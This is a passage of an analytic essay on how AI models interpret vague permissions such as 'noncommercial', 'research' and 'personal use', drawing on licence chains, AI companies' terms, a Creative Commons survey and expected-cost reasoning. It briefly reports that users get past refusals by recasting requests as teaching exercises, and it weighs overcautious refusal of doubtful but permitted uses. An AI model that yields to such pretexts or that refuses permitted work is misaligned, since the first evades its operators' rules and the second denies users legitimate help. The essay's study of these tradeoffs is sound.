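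*The Commercial Tax* (Sanchez and Dehnad, 2026) traces one such chain. It starts with MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset that developers use to train and test search systems. Its licence describes the data as "intended for non-commercial research purposes only". NVIDIA included MS MARCO in the training data for NV-Embed, a line of models that convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search by meaning. NVIDIA then released NV-Embed-v2 under a Creative Commons licence with the NC term, and the model's page rules out any commercial use.

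The wording of both licences and the presence of MS MARCO in the training data are documented. In May 2025, someone with an NVIDIA badge wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that NVIDIA had trained it on noncommercial datasets and so "could not declare it's commercial model". This partly explains the restriction, but the comment didn't name a dataset. Sanchez and Dehnad infer that MS MARCO was responsible, which they acknowledge is an inference, and they found no formal statement from NVIDIA. The inference is plausible, but the reason could have been another dataset, or several together. The comment also doesn't show that the law required NVIDIA to pass on the restriction, and the company may just have been cautious.

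If the inference is right, the restriction loosened between the dataset and the model. MS MARCO's licence mentions noncommercial *research*, whereas the NC term in NV-Embed-v2's licence allows any noncommercial use. A village history society that used NV-Embed-v2 to search its old newsletters would comply with the model's licence, though its purpose isn't research in most senses of the word. An AI model that checked only the last licence in the chain would miss the narrower condition.

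Papers that use a restricted model can fail to mention the restriction. Sanchez and Dehnad examined four leading systems for answering questions that require facts from several documents. Three used NV-Embed-v2 for their best results, and none of the three papers mentioned its licence. Four hand-picked papers can't show how common this is, but a company that copied one of those three systems from its paper would have had no warning of the restriction.

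Avoiding NV-Embed-v2 used to mean getting measurably worse search results. Sanchez and Dehnad ran 13 embedding models on the same 1,000 questions and measured the share of necessary passages that each returned in its top five results. Until July 2026, the best model with a commercial licence scored 2.31 percentage points below NV-Embed-v2. NVIDIA then released a commercially licensed model that performed about as well.

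The comparison is itself a good test of the word "research". Sanchez and Dehnad ran a noncommercial model to tell businesses what they would lose without it, and they published the results, so it was research as an activity and as an aim. In the institutional sense, the answer would differ between them, because Sanchez gives a company address and Dehnad gives one at Columbia University.

### What AI companies' terms leave researchers to guess

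Dataset licences at least mention research, but the terms of AI services often prohibit a practice and leave it unclear whether studying that practice is also prohibited. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause of Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, in a table and added any clauses that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They then considered what the clauses would mean for researchers. Anthropic's terms covered all 15 of the study's general categories, such as weapons and fraud, while xAI's covered seven.

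Several prohibitions describe routine work in social science. Anthropic prohibited building systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had a similar ban, but only for workplaces and educational settings. So a study of pupils' moods might break both companies' terms, while a study of football fans' moods might break Anthropic's but not that clause of OpenAI's. OpenAI also prohibited classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which much research on social media does.

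Psychologists have a further problem because some experiments depend on deceiving participants. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restricted passing off a chatbot as a human. Anthropic also banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but this clause was about developing a product or supporting a service. A laboratory experiment is arguably neither, and Davidson and colleagues say only that the clause "may" affect such work. They conclude more firmly that the terms would prohibit researchers from trying to break a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses.

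OpenAI required its own review and approval for "national security or intelligence purposes", and the team found no direct link for requesting it. They feared that the clause would rule out OpenAI's models for any project with military or security funding. That reading seems too strict, because the clause refers to purposes, and an army can fund research for other purposes, such as a study of sleep. The regional court in Hamburg also treated funding as separate from the nature of the research, though it was applying a different rule.

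Davidson and colleagues also note that companies that build AI systems may struggle to stay within the terms when they use another company's model as a benchmark. An insurer that only wants to choose which of two chatbots to buy is in a different position because it isn't building a competitor, but it would still have to find the right terms. For Google's Gemini, the researchers found separate terms for the Gemini programming interface and for Google's interfaces in general, plus a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and could not easily tell which applied.

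These are the team's own readings of the documents. They note that they did not interview affected researchers, so the study can't show how many projects the terms have stopped or whether the companies would object to those projects. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under "appropriate ethical oversight". This would help a university psychologist, who probably has an ethics committee, but it might do less for an independent researcher who finds the same flaws. The oversight requirement could therefore bring back the institutional sense of "research".

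### Personal use

"Personal use" can mean use by an individual rather than an organisation, use in private life rather than at work, or use in which nobody else receives the result. The University of Amsterdam's online repository, which hosts Quintais's article, lets people download or forward its texts without the owner's consent only for "strictly personal, individual use". A lawyer who downloads the article to prepare a client's case is an individual who reads it alone, but she is at work, and if she forwards it, somebody else receives it.

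The AI Act uses a clearer word, "non-professional", for one of these senses. Its preamble exempts people who develop or use models for "non-professional or scientific research purposes" from the copyright duties of model providers. "Non-professional" plainly refers to work, so it would not describe the lawyer.

AI companies' consumer terms are less precise. Anthropic limits trials to "personal, non-commercial" use without specifying which of the three senses of "personal" it means, though its archived British terms rule out business purposes.

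A ban on commercial use is easy to apply when a business promotes itself, and a mistake about it can count as negligence. Beckmann (2026) reports on a September 2026 case in which a Frankfurt court considered a TikTok video that contained someone else's music. TikTok's terms expressly did not allow commercial use of the piece, and the court held that the account holder's use was commercial. It also found the account holder at least negligent, because anyone who wants to use another person's work must check carefully that they are entitled to. The claim for damages still failed because the rights owner had not shown what it normally charged for a licence.

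A less obvious case is an employee who uses her own Claude account at home to draft an email to a customer about a late delivery. She is an individual, and the email earns her nothing extra. But she is writing it for her employer's business, so the British terms, read in their ordinary meaning, exclude it. The trial clause probably does too, because it requires the use to be both personal and noncommercial. Even if the email is personal because an individual wrote it, it is hard to call noncommercial. The same phrase in OpenAI's European terms would not stop her, since it sets no limit there.

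Most people would presumably call the email personal if it asks her manager for a day off to move house, even though she sends it from a work address to a colleague. An AI model that enforced "personal use only" by looking for signs of an office would refuse to help her. It might also help with the email to the customer if she pasted the text without saying what it was for.

The freelancer practises alone with personal-use software and hopes to earn money from the skill later. Her practice is personal in one sense, because she is an individual and nobody else receives the result. Whether it belongs to her private life may depend on the work she already does. If she is a translator, practising translation is training for her existing business, but teaching herself animation is not, because she has no animation business yet. Anthropic's British definition of a consumer, which depends on a person's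 trade, seems to make the same distinction. But those terms also ban business purposes whether or not the user already has a trade, so the ban might still cover a translator who is learning animation only to sell it.

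## How far do people agree about what counts as commercial?

The tests and senses above are ways a reader could understand a permission, but only a survey can show how people actually understand one. Creative Commons commissioned a substantial survey on "noncommercial" from Netpop Research, a market research firm, and published it in 2009. The Cologne appeal judges cited this study when they found the licence unclear.

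### How the study worked

The researchers first reviewed almost 100 real uses that people had raised on mailing lists and forums. They then studied people who create content and, some months later, people who use it. Both phases began with focus groups, which involved over 90 people in total, and ended with an online survey of American internet users. The first survey covered 1,000 people who had made something such as a photograph, a song or a blog in the past year. The second covered 1,005 who had viewed, downloaded or shared content online.

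No focus group could agree on a definition. Participants largely agreed on nine factors that matter, including whether the use makes money, who the user is, whether advertising appears and whether the purpose is charitable, but they disagreed about how much each factor counts. Some creators considered a use commercial if it involved any advertising. Some accepted that a user might recover the cost of distributing a work, but not if the costs included salaries.

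The researchers turned most of these factors into survey questions. Respondents first explained the difference between commercial and noncommercial use in their own words. The researchers then looked for "gatekeeping" factors, meaning facts that would by themselves decide whether a use is commercial. They wrote 16 short statements, for example that an individual would use the work, and showed each respondent eight of them. Respondents could answer that the use was definitely commercial, that it was definitely noncommercial, that it would depend, or that they didn't know.

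Next, respondents scored five broad kinds of use from 1 (definitely noncommercial) to 100 (definitely commercial): use that makes money, use alongside online advertising, use by an organisation, use by an individual, and use for a charitable purpose or social good. They then scored more detailed versions of two of the five, with their own first score displayed.

Creative Commons also ran an open poll alongside each survey and advertised it to its supporters. In total, 3,337 creators and 437 users responded, and almost half of each group were American. Respondents volunteered, so their answers don't represent the wider public. But they show what people who know the licences think, since 74% of the supporters who shared their work online had licensed it, compared with 17% of the American creators surveyed who shared theirs.

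### Money, advertising and everything else

People agreed most about money. Among those who gave a usable definition, 73% of creators and 76% of users defined commercial use as use that makes money. In the gatekeeping exercise, over three quarters of both groups said that a use was definitely commercial if it made money through sales, advertisements or some other route. The mean scores were 89.4 and 91.7 for making money, and 82.6 and 84.6 for advertising. The study's text and graphs are inconsistent about which group gave which score, but the gaps are small either way.

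Respondents showed no such agreement about what is noncommercial. When they defined the word themselves, their most common example was use by an individual, which only 19% of creators and 33% of users mentioned. About six in ten in both groups called a use definitely noncommercial if nobody made money from it. But when told only that an individual was using the work, about six in ten users called the use definitely noncommercial, while at least half of the creators wouldn't commit themselves.

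Charities and other organisations were even harder to classify. The table gives mean scores for some of the uses respondents rated, ordered from least to most commercial in the creators' view.

| Use | Creators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Private use at home or with friends | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| Course materials in a school that charges no tuition | 33.5 | 44.0 |
| Charitable purpose or social good, no details given | 34.1 | 45.0 |
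| Use by an individual, no details given | 40.2 | 23.8 |
| Not-for-profit, for a purpose the creator finds objectionable | 43.7 | 59.6 |
| Course materials in a school that charges tuition | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Page with advertisements that earn the user nothing | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| Not-for-profit's site, advertisements cover hosting | 59.2 | 71.7 |
| Government or state-run body | 64.4 | 74.3 |
| For-profit company, for a purpose the creator finds objectionable | 70.2 | 73.9 |
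| Page whose advertisements cover only hosting | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| Advertisement for another product | 88.5 | 87.1 |

The scores depended heavily on the details of the use. Advertising in general scored above 80, but creators gave 57.2 to a page whose advertisements earned the user nothing. When Creative Commons announced the results, it noted that many interpretations depended on the facts of the case, and gave the not-for-profit's site as an example. When a school began to charge tuition, its rating went from fairly noncommercial to slightly commercial.

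Some shifts in the ratings had nothing to do with commerce. Respondents rated a not-for-profit's use as more commercial if the creator of the work found its purpose objectionable. That objection is irrelevant under all five tests of "noncommercial", so some people apparently use "commercial" partly to mean "something a creator wouldn't want". Ratings also depended on which other uses were listed alongside. Users rated government use 74.3 when it appeared among uses by organisations, but 61.6 when it appeared among charitable uses.

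An average in the middle of the scale can mean that everyone finds the case doubtful, or that half are sure it is commercial and half are sure it isn't. The study reports means and confidence intervals, which don't distinguish between the two. But there are signs of real division. For charitable use by a not-for-profit, 13% of creators and 23% of users gave the lowest possible score, while some respondents gave the highest score to other uses by not-for-profits. Creative Commons put the raw data in the public domain, so anyone can work out how the scores for a given use were spread.

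Someone who plans to sell copies for profit can learn from the word "noncommercial" that they need permission, and hardly anyone would disagree. The blog post *Nonplussed by Non-Commercial* therefore goes too far in concluding from the scores that the concept is "so fluid" as to be useless. Its criticism is fairer for the middle of the table, where many ordinary uses fall.

### Creators and users

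Users scored nine of the twelve uses in the table as more commercial than creators did. The main exception was private use by individuals, which users rated as less commercial than creators did. People who earned money from their own works, or from using other people's, tended to rate uses as less commercial than people who earned nothing did.

Creative Commons knew of few disputes, and thought this might be because users are stricter than creators about what counts as commercial, which gives creators little to complain about. It admitted that only a more focused study could establish that this difference was real and held worldwide.

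The gap between creators' and users' answers may come partly from the questions, which asked creators about "your work" and users about work they would use themselves. More than four in ten of the people in the user survey had also created something, and they answered much as the other users did. If creating things changed what people count as commercial, their answers should have resembled the creators'.

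### Agreeing on a definition and disagreeing about cases

After the scoring, respondents read the definition in the NC term, which depends on whether a use is "primarily intended for" commercial advantage. The researchers didn't tell respondents where it came from. Among creators, 43% called it essentially the same as their own definition and 44% called it different but compatible. Among users, the figures were 42% and 43%. The study's best-known result, that 87% of creators and 85% of users accepted the definition, combines these two answers.

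People agree widely on the definition but little on the cases, partly because a definition can be "compatible" with someone's view without matching it. Suppose one person thinks a use is commercial whenever money changes hands, and another thinks it is commercial only when the aim is profit. Both could call the NC term compatible with their view and still disagree about a charity that sells copies at cost.

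The definition also leaves much open to interpretation. Focus-group participants complained that it defines "noncommercial" using the word "commercial", and that "primarily intended" was vague. Readers can fill such gaps with whatever they already believe. Creative Commons thought most respondents had done this, reading the term as a simpler rule that nobody may make any money.

Because the licence's definition includes the word "primarily", payment alone does not make a use commercial, and a hobby blogger whose advertisements only pay for her hosting is probably within the licence. Yet more than six in ten creators and users said that such a use was definitely commercial. Only 7% of creators and 11% of users later called the definition incompatible with their own, so many must have accepted a definition that conflicts with their answer about the blog. The few who rejected it seem to have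 read it more closely, since most of the users among them objected to "primarily" because they thought any payment made a use commercial.

The 87% and 85% also cover only part of each sample. The researchers put the question only to respondents who had offered their own definition. That left 775 of the 1,000 creators, so those who accepted the NC term were about two thirds of the creators surveyed. Because of a programming error, the researchers had to contact the users again, and only 532 replied.

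Respondents didn't notice much of this disagreement. Around three quarters of those who had given a definition believed other people understood the difference between commercial and noncommercial use as they did. After scoring a series of awkward cases, 73% of creators and 75% of users still wouldn't change their definitions. People can evidently adjust their verdicts case by case without feeling that their general idea of the word has changed. So an AI model and a user agreeing on what "noncommercial" means is weak evidence that they would agree on whether the user's project is noncommercial.

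### An American survey from the age of blogs

Both main surveys covered only Americans who answered in English and had joined a panel that rewards people for taking part. Only 5% of invited creators and 6% of invited users responded. The researchers matched the samples to the online population by age and gender, but the samples may still have differed from it in their attitudes to copyright.

The study's scenarios are dated. Respondents judged blogs, websites that aggregate other people's content, and "splogs", fake blogs that exist to collect advertising revenue. They were not asked about training a model, or about a company that releases a model free and charges for a better one. Nor did any scenario match the cases that Benjamin and colleagues raised about AI datasets, such as a university that may later patent its results. The scenarios resemble only two of the six test cases, the blogger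 and the charity.

The study also tested only the noncommercial category, and research use didn't come up. The low scores for private use at home suggest that people see personal and noncommercial use as closely related, but respondents never had to decide whether a use was personal.

Creative Commons invited others to build on the study or debunk it, and suggested repeating it in other countries. No one appears to have replicated it.

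### Later surveys

Rousse (2025), in *Open Licensing, Hidden Costs*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of over 1,200 Americans and found that only about 7% of American adults recognise the Creative Commons logo. This suggests that the licences have little influence on most people's views of "noncommercial". In the survey's experiment, participants saw either an ordinary copyright notice, a short Creative Commons label, or a full description of the licence with a brief introduction to Creative Commons. They then read seven stories about people reusing a work, and estimated how likely legal action was and what the consequences would be. Those who saw the full description expected harsher consequences. Participants didn't judge whether each use was commercial, so the results can't be used to update the 2009 scores.

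In *Interests, Concerns and Knowledge Gaps around Open Licenses* (2025), the American Association for the Advancement of Science describes its survey of researchers. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Does anyone really understand how Creative Commons licenses work?* (2025), 48% of them rated themselves as less than familiar with how open licences work. Commercial reuse of their work excited 36% and concerned 63%, and some felt both. Those answers measure how researchers feel about commercial reuse, but researchers who are equally worried about it may still disagree about what counts as commercial.

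Surveys about AI training have mostly asked about consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI, most of them in Europe, whether companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available work without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Of the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the groups is wide.

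British writers gave similar answers when the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society surveyed 13,574 of its members. Publishers Weekly reported that they weren't necessarily opposed to AI training, as long as they had given permission (91%), were paid fairly (96%) and were properly credited (87%).

These results don't settle whether the NC term permits training, because a photographer who chose an NC licence has already consented to some uses, and training may be one of them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis, argues that selling or licensing datasets and models would probably be commercial, as would charging for what a model generates. On that view, the NC term allows free datasets and free models trained on them, as long as no step is commercial. Loakman and Lin speculate that copyright holders would more readily give permission for models that are free to use. Neither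 work tested whether ordinary people draw the line at charging money.

### What a model can be expected to match

Developers may want a model to give words their ordinary meaning. This works for a use that makes a profit, because most people agree that it is commercial. It doesn't work for a use that only recovers the cost of copying and distribution, which 47% of American creators and 60% of users called definitely commercial. Whether or not the model treats such a use as commercial, a large share of competent speakers would disagree, and many would say that it depends.

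A test that marks the model against the majority answer treats a 60% majority like a 95% one, so it hides how much people disagree and rewards a model for sounding certain where people aren't. A better benchmark would record how human answers split and check whether the model's account of the case reflects that split. If six people in ten call a use commercial, the model should tell every user that people disagree, roughly how much, and which facts tend to change people's minds, rather than tell six users in ten that the use is commercial and the other four that it isn't.

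The benchmark also depends on whom the researchers ask. About six in ten Americans in the main surveys thought use on an ad-supported website was definitely commercial, but only three in ten Creative Commons supporters did. The supporters were self-selected, but they are also much more likely than the public to have put an NC licence on something. A model's advice to the hobby blogger would depend on whether it was predicting the reaction of the public or of the kind of person who licensed the picture.

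## How should a model settle a doubtful case?

A model can't settle a borderline case just by reporting what people mean by a word, because people disagree about these cases. It needs an interpretive convention, which is a stated rule for resolving doubt. Suppose a wildlife charity wants to print a set of NC bird photographs as a booklet and charge £3, the cost of producing each copy. There are at least six candidate conventions, and they lead to different answers about whether the charity may do this.

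### The words, the purpose and the rule-giver's wishes

The simplest convention is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. Its main advantage is that the charity and the photographer can both read the licence, whereas the charity doesn't know what the photographer was thinking when she chose it. Some lawyers want judges to consult language models about ordinary meaning. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, these lawyers hope that a model's answer will approximate how most people use a word, and that judges will have less room to pick the dictionary that suits them.

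An American insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT. The model answered that it could be, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object more to the assumption that there was one right answer than to the inconsistency. The booklet raises the same problem, because the Creative Commons survey found people divided over uses that only recover their costs, so ordinary meaning doesn't settle the case. A defender of the convention can reply that words settle most cases, and that a model needs something else only for the rest.

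Hart advised considering what the rule is for in such cases. If the NC term exists to stop people profiting from work that its maker gives away, the charity may print its booklet, because nobody profits. But a rule can have several aims. If the photographer sells a £12 book of the same pictures and chose the licence to protect it, a £3 booklet is what she wanted to prevent. A model that can choose among purposes can justify almost any verdict, and a more capable model will be better at finding the purpose that suits its user.

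Caputo describes a possible remedy from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued that judges reason mainly by analogy with decided cases. Two people can agree about a case while disagreeing about the reason, so they don't need a shared theory of what the rule is for. Most people would presumably let the charity give the booklet away, and would stop a bookshop from selling it for profit. The charity's sale resembles the gift because nobody profits, and the bookshop's sale because readers pay. The comparison narrows the argument to whether payment or profit matters more, though it doesn't decide the case.

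A model could instead predict what this photographer would say if asked. She is the person who can give permission, so if she would gladly agree, the model helps nobody by refusing. Her website may show whether she sells prints or has answered similar requests. However, her answer can differ from what the licence's purpose implies. If the charity campaigns to keep cats indoors and she owns cats, she might refuse for reasons unrelated to money.

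The objection is that the charity could then no longer rely on the licence. Two charities could do the same thing with two photographers' pictures and get opposite advice, because a model guessed differently about what each photographer would want. That is a serious problem for a public licence, which lets people use a work without asking. It matters less for an instruction that an operator writes for its own product, because the public doesn't rely on that text and the model can usually learn something about the operator's wishes from the rest of the system prompt.

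### Who should bear the doubt?

The Cologne appeal judges instead resolved the doubt against the party who had imposed the terms. Whoever writes a rule can usually make it clearer with little effort, and will have more reason to do so if unclear wording counts against them. The charity may print under this convention. The photographer could object that she only picked the licence from a menu, but that did not help the photographer in Cologne.

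This convention works when only the rule-giver stands to lose, but it is much weaker when a rule protects other people. If an AI company writes a vague rule about security testing and a model resolves the doubt in the user's favour, the person harmed may be the owner of a computer the user breaks into, who had no part in writing the rule.

A cautious model would instead treat every doubtful use as forbidden, which puts the loss on the user. The argument for this is that the charity can usually make up for a delay by writing to the photographer and printing next month, but it can't recall booklets it has sold. On the other hand, the photographer may never reply, and a model that looks hard enough can find some doubt in nearly any request. A defender could answer that caution should depend on how likely the use is to be forbidden and how much harm would follow. But the model then has to weigh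 the likely harms, so telling it to be cautious isn't enough.

The sixth convention is to ask a question or, if nobody can answer it, to describe the competing interpretations and let the person choose. The model should ask whoever can supply the missing information. The charity has already given all the relevant facts about its booklet, so only the photographer's answer would help. In the case of the company-funded university laboratory, the model can ask the staff, who can look up what the sponsor gets for its money.

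Asking the user to choose a reading respects their choice, but it can also be a way for the model to avoid the work. A charity that wanted advice gets a list of possibilities, and because it wants to print the photograph, it will be tempted to choose a reading that allows it. The photographer isn't in the conversation to object. But the model can set out the readings and still recommend one, with reasons, so the charity at least knows that the photographer might disagree.

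### What each mistake costs

A model can use a simple calculation to decide whether to allow, refuse or ask. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the booklet is forbidden, and that a wrongful use does 4 units of harm while a wrongful refusal does 1.

- Allowing the booklet is a mistake 30% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.
- Refusing it is a mistake 70% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

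The model should refuse, even though the booklet is more likely to be permitted than forbidden. Wrongly allowing the use is four times as bad here as wrongly refusing it, so allowing is better only if the chance that the use is forbidden is below 20%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%.

The model can also ask the photographer. If the answer would settle the matter, the only loss from asking is the trouble and delay. Suppose that loss is 0.1, compared with 1.2 for allowing the use and 0.7 for refusing it. Asking is then the best option, and it remains so until the loss from asking reaches 0.7.

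The answer may be unreliable, because the photographer might misunderstand the plan or someone else might reply for her. Suppose the answer is right nine times in ten and the model follows it. Wrongful uses then add 0.3 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.12 to the expected loss, and wrongful refusals add 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07. Asking adds 0.1, so the total is 0.29, less than half the expected loss from refusing. But if the answer were right less than about 63% of the time, the model would do better to refuse without asking, even if asking added no loss.

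The figures are invented, and what the 30% means depends on why the case is doubtful. If a word is ambiguous or a fact is missing, it can be the chance that one reading or fact is the right one. If a word is merely vague, it may have no exact boundary to be uncertain about, so the 30% has to be the chance of something else, such as the photographer objecting or a court siding with her. A model that gives a percentage should make clear which of these it is estimating.

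### Why the role matters

The best convention can depend on the model's role, because the consequences do. A model acting as an adviser rarely has to allow or refuse a use. It can tell the charity that the booklet is probably permitted but that the photographer could reasonably disagree, and the charity can decide whether to write to her.

An agent has to act, often while its user is away, so it should be warier of the lenient reading than an adviser should, especially before a step it can't reverse. A gatekeeper could get the best answer from the operator, but the operator usually isn't available during the conversation. It can ask the user, who may have a reason to give whichever answer gets help. So a gatekeeper will often have to predict what the operator would want.

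When a model judges something that has already happened, wrongly finding a violation can be worse than missing one. Suppose the charity has sold its booklets, and the model's verdict decides whether the charity loses its account with a printing service. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed violation, and the chance of a violation is still 30%, the expected harm is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from suspending the charity and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from clearing it. The model should clear the charity, even though it should have refused to help print the booklets at the same level of doubt. "Take the cautious reading" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because caution favours the photographer when the model is helping and the charity when it is judging. A judging model can also return "unclear" and pass the case to a person, if its developers allow it, much as a helping model can ask the user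 a question.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 combines several of these conventions (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, models should consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording, and take account of the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of developers, users, third parties and OpenAI. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When a model is acting for someone whose goals are unclear, it should be cautious and minimise "expected irreversible costs".

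One of the document's examples suggests an option between allowing and refusing. A user asks a model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model offers to show the user the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Similarly, an agent working for the charity could lay out the booklet and get a printer's quote while it waits for the photographer to reply.

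OpenAI also warns against asking too many questions. Models should avoid trivial ones, because users who have to confirm every small step may start to approve everything automatically. Each extra question then makes their answers less reliable.

Considering an instruction's purpose can narrow a permission as well as widen it. In another example, an operator describes its assistant as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for sports news. OpenAI wants the model to decline because the request goes against the spirit of the operator's prompt, although the prompt doesn't forbid anything. If the operator had written "personal use only", the same approach would probably allow the model to help write a speech for a colleague's retirement party, since the operator would presumably have been worried about business customers.

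When an instruction is ambiguous, a model should consider what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply. This is nearly the opposite of resolving doubt against whoever wrote the instruction. Models should also generally refuse to argue with users about how higher-level instructions apply. This protects operators from persistent users, but a user with a good argument about what the operator meant may fail to change the model's interpretation. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. Competition gives operators a reason to relax such rules, but it does less to correct a model that reads a reasonable rule too strictly, because the operator may never hear from the people the model turned away.

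OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenage users. The revision of 29 October 2026 is more relevant. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, it organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and clarifies how models should understand that intent and use judgment in unfamiliar situations. It also changes the guidance on side effects, so the 2025 rules about when an agent should hold back may be out of date.

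### Ambiguity collapse

Under any of the first five conventions, the model ends up with a single reading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that this can do harm even when the reading is reasonable. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one meaning of a vague or ambiguous term that has several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify meanings.

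People and courts also settle on single meanings, but the paper gives three reasons to treat models differently. Models are cheap to use and always available, so any habit of interpretation spreads widely. People tend to treat a model's polished reply as the final answer, while they might take a friend's opinion as something to think about. A court gives reasons under its own name and allows appeals, but a model's answer usually comes with neither.

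Some of the harm is to people's own thinking, which the paper compares with the effect of American law school rankings. Applicants used to read about schools, visit them and work out what they wanted from a legal education, but after one ranking became dominant they could rely on it instead. Similarly, a charity that gets a plain "yes" may never consider whether it should write to the photographer. The paper also warns that people could lose practice in reasoning about unclear questions, and that AI companies could gain power over meanings that judges and other accountable people used to settle.

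Other harms come from what the answer leaves out. When an Iowa school district screened its library with ChatGPT, the Bible was a classic borderline case, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide. An answer can also conceal a value judgment, which the paper calls "normative smuggling". A manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified" may think she has learned a fact about the applicants, when the model chose a definition for her. Likewise, a model that rejects the booklet because "selling is commercial" treats payment as more important than profit without disclosing that choice.

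The remaining harms build up over many conversations. One model's reading can become standard if other systems reuse its answers, and if every model reads "noncommercial" alike, people may forget that other readings exist. If models give different readings to different users, photographers and charities may use the same word and misunderstand each other. Vague wording can also help people cooperate. Diplomats leave treaty clauses open so that states with different interests can sign, and the NC term may similarly let photographers who dislike profiteers share a licence with photographers who want to help poor institutions.

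Agreement between models would not remove these concerns. When He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic has used to train Claude, the models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think unanimous answers might have been more troubling, because they would have made a contested choice look like the only correct reading.

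The main reply is that a useful model must often pick one reading. An agent either orders the booklets or doesn't, and an image generator that draws a woman in a kitchen has to give her some age. The paper accepts this and objects only where the choice leads to one of the harms it describes. Ambiguity is also more useful in some words than in others. Rival ideas of democracy can improve a political debate, but a charity with a printing deadline mostly wants to know whether the photographer will complain. The paper's argument is also conceptual, and its examples illustrate the harms without measuring how often they occur.

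Its criticism is strongest where a model hides that it made a choice, which is easier to avoid than choosing. A model can tell the charity that it would treat sales at cost as commercial, that many people wouldn't, and that an email to the photographer would settle the matter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest controls that let users switch between a best guess and a set of alternatives. For models that must return verdicts, they describe a system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy and, if the verdicts differ, sends the case to the people who write the policy.

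### When a user says it is for research

Sometimes the rule is clear enough and the doubt is about the user. For example, someone may say that their work is for research when the model cannot check. The claim is still evidence, but it is weaker if many people with a forbidden purpose would say the same thing.

Suppose again that 30% of the people making a certain request have a forbidden purpose, and that everyone with a permitted purpose mentions research. If half of those with a forbidden purpose also mention research, about 18% of all the people who mention it have a forbidden purpose. That is below the 20% cutoff from the earlier example, so the model should help people who mention research, though it would have refused based on the 30% figure alone. If more than about 58% of the people with a forbidden purpose would mention research, the share rises above 20% and the model should refuse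 even when research is mentioned.

How bad each mistake would be matters even more. If a wrongful use were 40 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the claim would be enough only if fewer than about 6% of people with a forbidden purpose would make it. So it can be sensible to take someone's word about a collection of birdsong recordings, but to want much more than their word when misuse could injure people.

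A claim about purpose also becomes weaker evidence once people learn that it works. Henderson and Lemley (2025) observe in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that users can sometimes get past a model's refusal by presenting the same request as a teaching exercise. But disbelieving everyone harms honest users, especially independent researchers, who have no university to vouch for them. A refusal may also deter honest people more than dishonest ones, who try another story. A model can partly address both problems by giving only the help that the stated purpose requires, so that people gain less from a false claim.

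It also helps to separate claims about the user from claims about the rule. "I am a doctoral student" is a factual claim the model can weigh. "Your rule covers doctoral students" is an argument about what the rule-giver meant, and OpenAI tells its models not to let users' arguments change how they interpret higher-level instructions. When a user combines the two in one sentence, the model has to consider the factual claim without accepting the interpretation.

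### Terms that a court might not enforce

All six conventions assume that the permission has some legal force. Henderson and Lemley doubt that many AI companies' terms do. The photographer can forbid people to copy her pictures because she owns the copyright in them. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect most model weights or outputs, so a company that licenses them may have no rights to license. The company could sue for breach of contract instead, but American copyright law overrides some contract claims that would give it the control copyright denies it. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts, but no model creator had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

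Courts are more likely to enforce noncommercial terms than bans on building a competing model. A court might treat "free for noncommercial use" as a demand that commercial users pay, and courts often uphold promises to pay. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit upheld a ban on commercial use of a database. But in 2024, Judge Alsup rejected claims by X, the social network, against a company that had collected and sold X's public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system, and he counted X's wish for payment against it. Henderson and Lemley add that a company that wants payment can ask for it, whereas a noncommercial term excludes some users at any price. They also expect courts to scrutinize vague restrictions more closely than specific ones.

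One could conclude that a model should ignore such terms, because treating them all as binding gives companies enforcement that no court has granted them, in every conversation where the terms come up. Henderson and Lemley warn that even unenforceable terms can discourage good-faith research. They cite Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models, which bans attempts to bypass safety measures and makes no exception for researchers.

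But a model that ignored the terms would be deciding a question on which American courts disagree, and the answer may differ in other countries. A company can also close an account without going to court. Some users will want to keep an agreement whatever a court would do. Henderson and Lemley cite work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should honour contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them.

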